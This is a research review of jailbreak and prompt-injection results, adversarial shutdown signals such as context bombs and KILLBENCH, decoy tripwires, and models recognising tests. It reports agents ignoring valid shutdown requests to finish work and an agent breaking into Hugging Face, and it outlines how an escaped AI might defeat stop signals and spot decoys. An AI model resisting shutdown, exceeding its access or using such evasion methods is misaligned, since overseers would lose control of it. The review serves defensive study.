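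In 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the news site The Decoder reports. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including ones where the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for harms outside biology, which suggests OpenAI had extended its stronger protections to cybersecurity.

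AISI jailbroke the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before its release, and developed some of the jailbreaks within hours. The security vendor Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* takes this from OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The jailbroken model was apparently as good at hacking as before. OpenAI reproduced the attacks AISI reported and took measures against them.

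The number of expert hours an attack takes may soon be a poor measure of its difficulty. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with a similar tool would need less expertise, but would still have to pay for the queries and avoid detection.

### What a jailbreak costs

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They made 1,000 attacks by combining known jailbreak components at random, and another 500 with guidance from experts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. FAR AI's summary of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates the dollar cost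 of jailbreaking the two strongest models.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The experts mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. Newer versions weren't always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in every other area the newer model had about as many as its predecessor or more.

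If three in every 1,000 random combinations worked, a tester who tried 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including AISI's automated technique. That helps explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could withstand all 1,500 attacks even though AISI had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI had also had time to respond to AISI's findings.

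A model that resists universal jailbreaks can still comply with individual harmful requests. The research institute AI4I (2026) tested automated attacks that adapt to their target, and the strongest kind succeeded on 11.5% of harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of those to Claude Fable 5. Such attacks would be much less useful than a universal jailbreak to someone who needs answers to a hundred related questions, such as a would-be bioterrorist.

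Differences in robustness between developers matter most for misuse, because a criminal can try Grok if Claude refuses to help. The difficulty of misuse therefore depends on the least robust model that is capable enough for the task. A hijacker usually has to attack whichever model the victim uses, so a company can protect itself by choosing a robust one.

### Competitions to hijack agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a competition to attack agents built on 22 models. The security company Gray Swan held it in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from AISI and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, for instance by showing one patient's medical records to another. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Prompt injection worked in 27.1%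 of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that the user typed directly.

The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Most of the models failed in nearly every job within 10 to 100 attempts. This result measures how well an attacker can do with a stock of proven attacks, so it is weaker evidence of how hard it is to invent new ones.

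*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder goal. Participants had to use prompt injection to make an agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. For example, an assistant asked to check for urgent emails might mark one about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

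These participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know as much. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ways to break any of the models. Some of those successes reused the same idea, such as one template that worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

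Attacks that broke robust models also transferred much better than attacks that broke vulnerable ones. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who can't practise on the target would therefore do better to practise on the most robust model available. This applies equally to criminals and to people trying to stop an escaped AI, for whom an old or weak model may be a poor substitute for the target.

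### Injection rates in system cards

Success rates for prompt injection were already falling in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But the companies are hard to compare using only their own figures. A comparison by VentureBeat shows that Google reported only relative improvements for Gemini 3, and that only Anthropic published how success rates rise with repeated attempts.

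Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares Anthropic's models with OpenAI's on a benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic found that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attacker had 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0%, 5.5% and 20.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5, whose rate with 15 attempts was 20.8%, and the two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

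Anthropic doesn't treat the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as comparable, because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model. Dziemian and colleagues provide some evidence of progress at Google. When they replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But participants had practised on the older model but not the newer one, which may explain part of the difference.

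Letting models reason for longer helped in many of OpenAI's laboratory tests but had mixed effects on these agents. In coding tasks, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.0% of the time with extended reasoning and 17.4% without it. When the model used a web browser, attacks succeeded more often with extended reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

### Why a low rate per attempt is not enough

A 1% success rate sounds reassuring, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

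1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. If p falls to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That can make an attack impractical for a person typing by hand, but not necessarily for a program.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula's estimates are often too high. The table compares these estimates with measured rates. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic.

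| Model | Success rate of one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

One reason for the gap is that p is an average over many situations. An agent that always fails in five situations out of 100 and never in the other 95 would have an average failure rate of 5%, but repeated attempts in the same situation would not change the outcome.

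But attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts. The testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% in conversations with several turns, according to VentureBeat. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many victims. If someone sends 10,000 agents a malicious email that works 1% of the time, about 100 agents will obey it, although each owner receives only one suspicious message.

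### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

According to Superalign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. Programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms. They could solve it by sending their own commands to the database separately from the user's text, so that the database never ran the text as a command. Developers can train a language model to give a stranger's email less authority than a request from its owner, but without such a separation they can't guarantee that it always will.

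OpenAI likewise conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more hopeful, because no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Attackers had 10 attempts at each scenario, 1,290 in all. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of working, all 1,290 would still fail in about 8% of such tests. The absence of successful attacks is an excellent result for people using browser agents, but it doesn't rule out a rare exploit that works reliably.

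Anthropic's safeguards also don't require the model to recognise every malicious instruction. One filter checks what the agent reads and another checks what it is about to do, so an attack has to get past both. This design avoids the Centre's objection because it allows for the model sometimes obeying the wrong person, but it still depends on filters that an attacker may learn to fool. In 2025, FAR AI tested a method that defeats layers of filters one at a time, and it succeeded 71% of the time on requests where conventional attacks had always failed.

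### The model, its filters and its users' accounts

Developers can make a product harder to break by training the model to resist attacks, adding filters around it, or watching for suspicious accounts. Published attack success rates often reflect several of these defenses at once, so it is hard to tell how robust the model itself is. Anthropic's browser tests are unusually informative because they show results with and without the filters. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one of 10 attempts succeeded, with each model using extended reasoning.

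| Model | Scenarios broken without filters | Scenarios broken with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

All four products look about equally safe with the filters on. Without the filters, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than half of the scenarios, but against Sonnet 5, a less capable model, in only 7%. The models themselves can evidently become much more robust from one version to the next, as Opus 5 did, but greater capability doesn't guarantee greater robustness.

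Filters also account for much of the difference between Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology so that anyone can use it. When a filter on the earlier Fable 5 detected a dangerous request, a weaker model answered instead, according to HEAL Security. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, but within days of the release a well-known jailbreaker announced that he had got past its safeguards.

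Developers can repair a filter quickly. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that after a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the attack in over 99% of cases. But a new filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the same attack might still work on a copy running without it.

OpenAI's figures suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol also relied heavily on its filters. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's training, so the figures probably exclude the filters. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to refuse without its filters, even though the complete product withstood every attack in FAR AI's tests.

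Account monitoring can stop an attacker without making any single attempt less likely to succeed. OpenAI looks for misuse after the fact and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to respond differently to users it has flagged. These measures make repeated attempts harder, since an attacker may lose the account long before the hundredth try. They help less against hijackers, who work through the victim's account.

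Openly published models lack most of this protection. Anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals and switch off its filters, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. In May 2026, FAR AI reported that low-skill attackers had bypassed the safeguards of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on closed models may therefore delay misuse by only several months, though AISI argues that society can use that time to prepare.

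A thief who steals a closed model's weights is in much the same position and has little need for a jailbreak. An AI that escapes would also leave behind its developer's filters and account monitoring, unless it built its own filters. People who wanted to hijack it, or stop it by planting text for it to read, would then have to overcome only the model's own defenses. The test results without filters are the best available guide to their chances, though none of these models was trying to evade its developers during the tests. These results suggest that an escaped Mythos 5 would be much easier to exploit than the finished product, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would be much harder to exploit than Mythos 5, even without filters.

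## Stopping a running AI through what it reads

Adversarial shutdown means halting a running AI with an input that exploits a weak point, without access to its weights or the machines it runs on. This may be possible because an AI agent that browses the web or breaks into computers has to read text that other people control, and they could put such an input in that text. But it may not work in practice, even if weak points last.

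A stop signal can fail because the AI never sees it, either because the AI doesn't visit the right page or because a filter removes the text first. It can also fail because the AI sees the signal and carries on. If an AI has a 50% chance of reaching a signal and a 60% chance of stopping once it has read it, the signal will stop it only 30% of the time. Experiments in which the researchers deliver the signal themselves measure only the chance that the AI stops after reading it.

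### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, October 2024) describes an early attempt, a program called Mantis that defends a server against AI hackers. Mantis runs fake services that look easy to break into, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds instructions to the reply in a form that a person looking at the screen wouldn't see. It waits for the break-in because that confirms the visitor is hostile. Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to manipulate once they had made some progress towards their goal.

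Mantis's instructions either lead the attacking agent into an endless series of pointless steps, which wastes its owner's money, or get it to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer. Mantis both defeated the attack and carried out its sabotage more than 95% of the time against agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it stalls or counterattacks, and doesn't cleanly halt the agent. It also relies on prompt injection, which the best models now resist far better than the models of 2024 did, so it would probably do much worse today.

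### KILLBENCH

In *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent*, Lee and Park (2025) hid text in web pages that was meant to make a harmful agent refuse to continue. Their method, AutoGuard, uses one language model to write the text and another to judge whether the agent stopped. The first model revises the text after two failures and moves on to the next harmful request after three successes. Producing such a text cost about $5.

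Early versions of the paper reported that AutoGuard stopped several models more than 80% of the time and had a negligible effect on useful agents. But although one signal stopped 88.9% of disguised attempts to collect personal data with GPT-4o, five signals produced by the same method averaged only 67.3%. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, a finished product, stopped in only 10 to 40% of tests. It often recognised the text as a likely prompt injection, paused and asked its user whether to continue, and a malicious user would say yes.

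In 2026, Lee and Park, now working with Kim, published a much larger test called KILLBENCH. It has 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The researchers tried four kinds of signal:

- an injected order to stop
- a warning that the task is illegal or unethical
- a string of apparent nonsense of the kind that an automated search called GCG finds
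- a text written by AutoGuard

They also tried four kinds of agent. Three were an ordinary agent, one with a system prompt telling it to ignore such signals, and one that handled images as well as text. Each ran on Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The fourth was built on an uncensored version of Qwen 3.5, making 13 combinations of agent and model. The table shows the share of runs that each signal halted, averaged over the models and excluding runs in which the model had already refused the task.

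| Signal | Ordinary agent | Told to ignore signals | Handles images | Uncensored | All 13 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 57% | 16% | 70% | 39% | 47% |
| Order to stop | 63% | 8% | 71% | 36% | 46% |
| Warning | 30% | 7% | 37% | 0.2% | 23% |
| Nonsense string | 5% | 3% | 4% | 0% | 4% |

AutoGuard had the best average, at 47.1%, and its best single result was 98.1%, for the image-handling agent on Grok 4.3. But a plain order to stop did almost as well on average, so AutoGuard's revisions added little against agents that weren't expecting a signal. Results varied widely by model, with AutoGuard halting the ordinary agent in 83% of runs on GPT-5.2 but only 22% on Gemma 4. Agents that stopped after reading a nonsense string almost never mentioned the string in their reasoning, so most would probably have stopped anyway.

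An attacker can easily weaken such signals by telling the agent to ignore them. On Grok 4.3, this instruction cut AutoGuard's success from 71% of all runs to 31%, and the plain order's from 85% to 6%. AutoGuard's revision process does seem to help here, perhaps because its writer practises against agents whose instructions disguise what the agents are doing.

Even these figures may be too high, because KILLBENCH assumes that the agent receives the signal. The researchers also ran each combination only once, although signals from the same method can vary widely in effectiveness. In the early version's tests of agents looking for security flaws, five AutoGuard signals stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 61% of the time, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

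### The cost to useful agents

KILLBENCH also contradicts the earlier claim that the signals do not interfere with useful agents. In the early version, GPT-4o completed 54 of 60 harmless tasks without AutoGuard's signals and 52 with them. In KILLBENCH, agents with harmless tasks succeeded 79% of the time on ordinary pages, but 22%, 1.6% and 0.8% of the time with the three signals that halted harmful agents.

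A shop that put one of these signals on its website would therefore turn away most customers who sent an AI to buy something. Signals make more sense in places where useful agents rarely go, or in an emergency serious enough that people would accept losing useful agents for a while. In an emergency, the harm from losing them would depend on how much of the economy relied on agents by then.

The nonsense strings reduced useful agents' success to 48%, although they hardly stopped any harmful ones. They may have made the harmful agents worse at their tasks too. KILLBENCH wouldn't show this, because it records whether an agent stopped, not whether it achieved the harm. People might want to use a string that made a dangerous AI fail at half of what it tried, even if the AI never stopped.

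### Context bombs

Tracebit, a security company, sells decoys such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder reads them. The alarm may come too late to stop an AI. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in the company's earlier tests, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys gave defenders only about eight minutes' warning. Tracebit therefore tried adding text to the decoys so that they would stop an AI as well as reveal it.

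Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short strings that touch on subjects a model's guardrails forbid, such as dangerous biology. When an agent that has been hacking without refusing reads one of these strings, the guardrails end the session. For Chinese models, strings about politically sensitive topics, written in Chinese, worked better.

The test took place in an imitation of a company's cloud account, with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. Each agent started with a low-level access key and instructions to explore the account fully and do as much as it could without destroying anything. In some runs the account had no decoys, and in the others it had one fake secret containing a context bomb. Over 152 runs with five models, the bombs had these effects:

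| Outcome | Without a bomb | With a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Agent also planted a lasting way back in | 36% | 1% |
| Agent completed at least one route of attack | 91% | 15% |

Claude Opus 4.8 went from gaining administrator access in 93% of runs to never gaining it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had completed a route in 90% of runs, no longer completed any. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but its success rate still fell from 80% to 22%.

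These results are impressive, and unlike KILLBENCH, the test required the agents to find the signal themselves. But the instruction to explore everything made that easier. An agent with a specific target might go straight to it and never open the decoy. Every agent that completed a route with a bomb present also set off the decoy's alarm, so these agents did read the text. They must have either completed a route before reading it or carried on after reading it.

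Tracebit has a commercial interest in the result, since it now offers context bombs as part of its product. The test was also small, averaging about 15 runs per model in each condition. An agent that gained administrator access 18% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing 15 times in a row. Because the runs without bombs had no decoys, the test can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy, although a decoy without the text would probably have much less effect.

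A string that triggers a refusal when it is nearly all the model sees usually fails in the middle of an attack, when the model has already read tens of thousands of tokens. So Tracebit tested many candidates on agents doing routine jobs in a small simulated account, and kept only the few that still worked in the full test.

Where the bombs are placed can limit the harm to useful agents. A hacker's agent is likely to read every secret in an account, while an agent fixing a fault usually reads only the secret it needs. A company can also choose bombs that affect other developers' models but not the one its own staff use, though this choice would help little if the dangerous AI and the useful ones were copies of the same model.

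### Guardrails and obedience

A context bomb works by triggering a model's safety guardrails. The model understands the text, and the guardrails respond roughly as their developer designed them to, but in the wrong situation. Making a model more intelligent therefore won't necessarily remove this weak point. In Tracebit's test, the bombs most reliably stopped the two models that were best at hacking, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

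But people can remove a safety feature, and Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own machines. Tracebit hasn't tested its strings on such models. Developers may also weaken the strings' effect by accident. Honest customers are annoyed when a model abandons a long task because one file mentions a biological weapon, so developers have a good reason to make guardrails less sensitive to text that the model merely reads.

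In some cases the guardrails are separate from the model. Tracebit stopped Chinese models that it accessed through Chinese providers. Its example of a halted DeepSeek run ends with an error message about risky content, which suggests that the provider's filter ended the session. An attacker running the same model on their own computer would not face that filter.

One commenter on Schneier's post thought that models without guardrails might be even easier to subvert with injected instructions. KILLBENCH gives some support to the idea that they remain vulnerable, since an order to stop halted the uncensored model in 36% of runs and AutoGuard halted it in 39%. Warnings halted it in only 0.2%, because they depend on a tendency to refuse tasks the model recognizes as wrong, and training had removed that tendency. Orders can still work because uncensored models continue to follow instructions in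 the text they read.

AutoGuard's 39% is an average of uneven results, however. It halted the uncensored model in 14% of the runs about cybercrime, 8% of those about other illegal activity, 2% of those about harassment and none of those about bias, so the average depends on much higher rates in other scenarios. The plain order was more consistent, halting the model in 16 to 48% of runs in the same four scenarios.

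### Genuine and planted requests

Developers are trying to prevent prompt injection by making agents ignore orders from strangers. If they succeed, orders to stop will fail too, unless the agent can tell who sent them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on both problems. It inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents doing programming work and recorded what the model did next.

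In the main experiment, the models could use a tool to check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature. They failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Without a signature to check, non-compliance on those tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen, and from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

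Biyani and colleagues then hid a request to stop in files and database results that the agents read during the same tasks. The agents should have ignored this request. The table compares how often each model ignored a genuine but unsigned request with how often it obeyed a planted one.

| Model | Disregarded a genuine request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
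| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Most of the models that were hardest to stop with planted text also disregarded genuine requests. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well at both resisting planted text and following genuine requests. Strangers could still easily stop Gemini 3.1 Pro by planting a polite, official-sounding notice, but had almost no chance of stopping Fable 5. However, the planted requests were ordinary, and nobody had searched for wording that would work on a particular model. A context bomb might succeed where a request fails, because it doesn't depend on the model accepting anyone's authority.

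A signature helps a cooperative agent recognise its operator, but doesn't force the agent to stop. In recordings of real programmers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had checked the signature and found it valid. Some agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 received a notice that it had used most of its budget and must stop, it decided to finish its fix quickly before the money ran out.

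### An AI with its own reasons to continue

All of these agents were working for someone else. An AI that had its own goals and resisted shutdown to pursue them would have much more reason to prepare for attempts to stop it. KILLBENCH suggests that this might be easy, since a single instruction made agents much harder to stop. A person wrote that instruction, but an AI that wanted to keep running could write it for its own copies.

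The AI could also have another model check everything before reading it. When Lee and Park gave a GPT-4o agent such a filter in early experiments, AutoGuard's success rate against attempts to collect personal data fell from 89% to 9%. They argued that the filter would be impractical to use widely, because it made the agent three times slower and raised its costs by 32%. But the extra cost was less than one cent per task, which wouldn't deter an AI trying to survive. People would have to find text that got past the filter and still stopped the agent.

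Context bombs might keep working on an escaped AI if its refusals came from its training, because an AI can be unable to suppress a trained refusal even when it works against the AI's goals, but they would stop working if the refusals came from a provider's filter. None of the experiments shows how much of Opus 4.8's drop from 93% to zero would remain after an escape.

Halting one session may not be enough either. Another commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that a hacker whose agent has stopped can read the log, remove the offending text and start again. A rogue AI could have a simple program restart it, or run many copies at once. If each of 100 copies independently had a 98.1% chance of stopping, KILLBENCH's best result, the chance that all of them stopped would be only about 15%. At the average rate of 47.1%, the chance that even five copies all stopped would be about 2%. Copies of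 one model tend to react alike, so these odds would improve if the signal worked well on that model and worsen if it didn't.

Traps that use the AI's own aims may carry over better. Mantis offered agents what looked like progress, so it never had to persuade them to give up. An AI that badly wanted to get into a computer might fall for this whoever it was working for. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky similarly use agents' biases, limited memory and trouble with unusual text to mislead them or trap them in loops. These flaws have little to do with a model's refusal training, but a more capable AI is likely to have fewer of them.

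Such traps mainly delay an AI. Tracebit has moved toward using them this way. Its *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), which covers 773 tests of seven models, describes context bombs that waste an agent's effort, steer it away from real targets or get it to reveal its intentions. Tracebit reports that after one of OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI also recommended decoys to slow agents down, because an agent that can't tell whether a password is real has to be more careful. A delay is useful if it gives people time to cut off the AI's access or find the machines it is running on.

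Researchers could test much of this without waiting for an AI to escape. Biyani and colleagues didn't test agents with misaligned goals, or agents that could prevent a request from being sent, for example by manipulating the operator. They suggest repeating their experiment on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Adding context bombs and traps to that experiment would show whether a signal still works on a model that tries to continue. Letting the model choose its own filters and instructions would show how long the signal keeps working.

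## Tripwires for an AI that expects them

A trap makes use of what an AI is trying to do, whereas a message meant to halt the AI has to overcome it. If an AI would steal a password or escape through an unguarded network connection, people can leave out a fake one and wait for the AI to try it. Whether this would catch a dangerous AI depends largely on how well the AI can spot a fake.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggested tripwires that would monitor an AI and shut it down if it seemed to be behaving dangerously. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) developed the idea. Its "semantic" tripwires look for warning signs in the AI's thoughts or plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers. Its "technical" tripwires examine only how the AI runs, for instance whether it has modified itself or is executing code where it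 shouldn't. The paper also proposed fake escape paths, based on the honeypots that security teams use to attract hackers.

In 2017 nobody could design a semantic tripwire in any detail, because the AIs it would monitor didn't exist yet. Developers now use other models to monitor what reasoning models write before answering, but the newest models are getting better at evading such monitors.

An AI has an obvious reason to bypass or remove a tripwire, and Babcock and colleagues accept that an AI with full control of its own hardware could do so. They therefore want barriers inside the system that keep the AI from disabling its tripwires or finding out what they are. They thought it would be easier to keep secrets from a contained AI than from ordinary hackers, because its developers control everything it learns from. That argument is weaker now that developers train language models on huge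 amounts of public text. Tracebit expects its own research on decoys to end up in training data before long.

### What the AI has to get wrong

A decoy relies on a weak point, since the AI has to mistake it for the real thing, but the mistake needn't come from a flaw in the AI. If a fake password looks exactly like a real one until somebody uses it, even a more intelligent AI can't tell them apart. Such a decoy would therefore still work on an AI that had repaired all its blind spots.

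Most decoys are imperfect because they lack the traces people leave when they use real things. Tracebit gives the example of a decoy that nobody has opened for six months. A human hacker might not check, but an AI can go through enough data to notice when the decoy was last opened, or that it doesn't match anything around it.

Suppose 1 in 20 of an AI's opportunities to misbehave is a decoy, and the AI can't tell which. The chance that 30 attempts set off at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%. If the AI instead recognises and avoids nine in ten decoys, only one in 191 of the opportunities it takes will be a decoy, and the chance of an alarm in 30 attempts falls to about 15%.

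| Decoys the AI recognises | Chance of an alarm in 30 attempts | Average number of real opportunities taken before the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 19 |
| Half | 54% | 38 |
| Nine in ten | 15% | 190 |
| 99 in 100 | 1.6% | 1,900 |

Even if the AI can't recognise any decoys, it exploits an average of 19 real opportunities before it hits a decoy. That may be acceptable if each involves only looking at a forbidden file, but not if each is an attack on a power grid. In this example, an AI that waits for a single decisive opportunity has only a 5% chance of picking a decoy, even if it can't recognise them.

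Developers could add more decoys. To get back to 78.5% against an AI that recognises nine in ten, they would need ten decoys for every 19 real opportunities, so about a third of everything that might tempt the AI would be fake. The calculation also assumes that each decoy has an independent chance of fooling the AI, but an AI that has worked out how its developers make decoys may recognise all of them. Babcock and colleagues suggest preventing an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, which would make it harder for the AI to learn how the decoys are made.

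### Decoys against AI hackers

The best evidence for decoys comes from Tracebit, a company that sells them. In its paper *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, ten leading models attacked a cloud account containing decoys, which the security industry calls canaries. In 95.9% of runs the decoys raised the alarm before the attack succeeded, and the median warning came eight minutes before the first critical action. Tracebit reports 951 attack runs in total but elsewhere counts 599 scored runs, so the percentage may be based on fewer than 951.

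Decoys also caught every agent that completed a route of attack in Tracebit's tests of context bombs. Tracebit told those agents to be stealthy where possible, but not that the account might contain decoys. A dangerous AI would probably assume there were some. Independent researchers at Ben Gurion University, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, have also designed fake data specifically to lure and expose language models.

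The advantage may shrink as models improve. In October 2026, Tracebit reported that more capable models were already proving harder to deceive. When it set nine newer traps in an account at once, four of the seven models tested reached none of their objectives in 40 runs. OpenAI's Astra still reached at least one objective in eight out of ten runs, though it spent 81 minutes per run instead of nine.

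### Models that recognise tests

Many safety tests resemble decoys because they give a model a chance to misbehave where it can't do any harm. If models can recognise the tests, a dangerous AI could presumably recognise some decoys too.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be undergoing a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, according to Fortune (2025). It did so most often when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the result an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

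Later models have mostly voiced more suspicion that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such suspicion in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra reached 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

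Anthropic's findings for Claude Mythos Preview are less clear. The model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests. The clear cases came mostly from the most extreme scenarios.

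All these figures count only what a model writes down. In an earlier round of testing, Apollo found voiced awareness in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that such a fall could mean the model is less aware of the test or just shows its awareness less. The two rounds also gave very different figures for GPT-5.5, so rates from different sets of tests can't be compared directly.

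A realistic setting seems to make a test much harder for an AI to recognize. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' records and had Astra continue each one in a simulated workspace. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. When another model saw the real and simulated versions of a task together, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. However, these were ordinary tasks, and a convincing opportunity to do something terrible may be harder to fake.

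### Avoiding a trap for the wrong reason

OpenAI has also tested a decoy, after one of its agents broke into Hugging Face while working on difficult hacking problems. In these problems, a model proves that it has broken into a target by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and put a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that was easier to break into but wasn't part of the task. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs.

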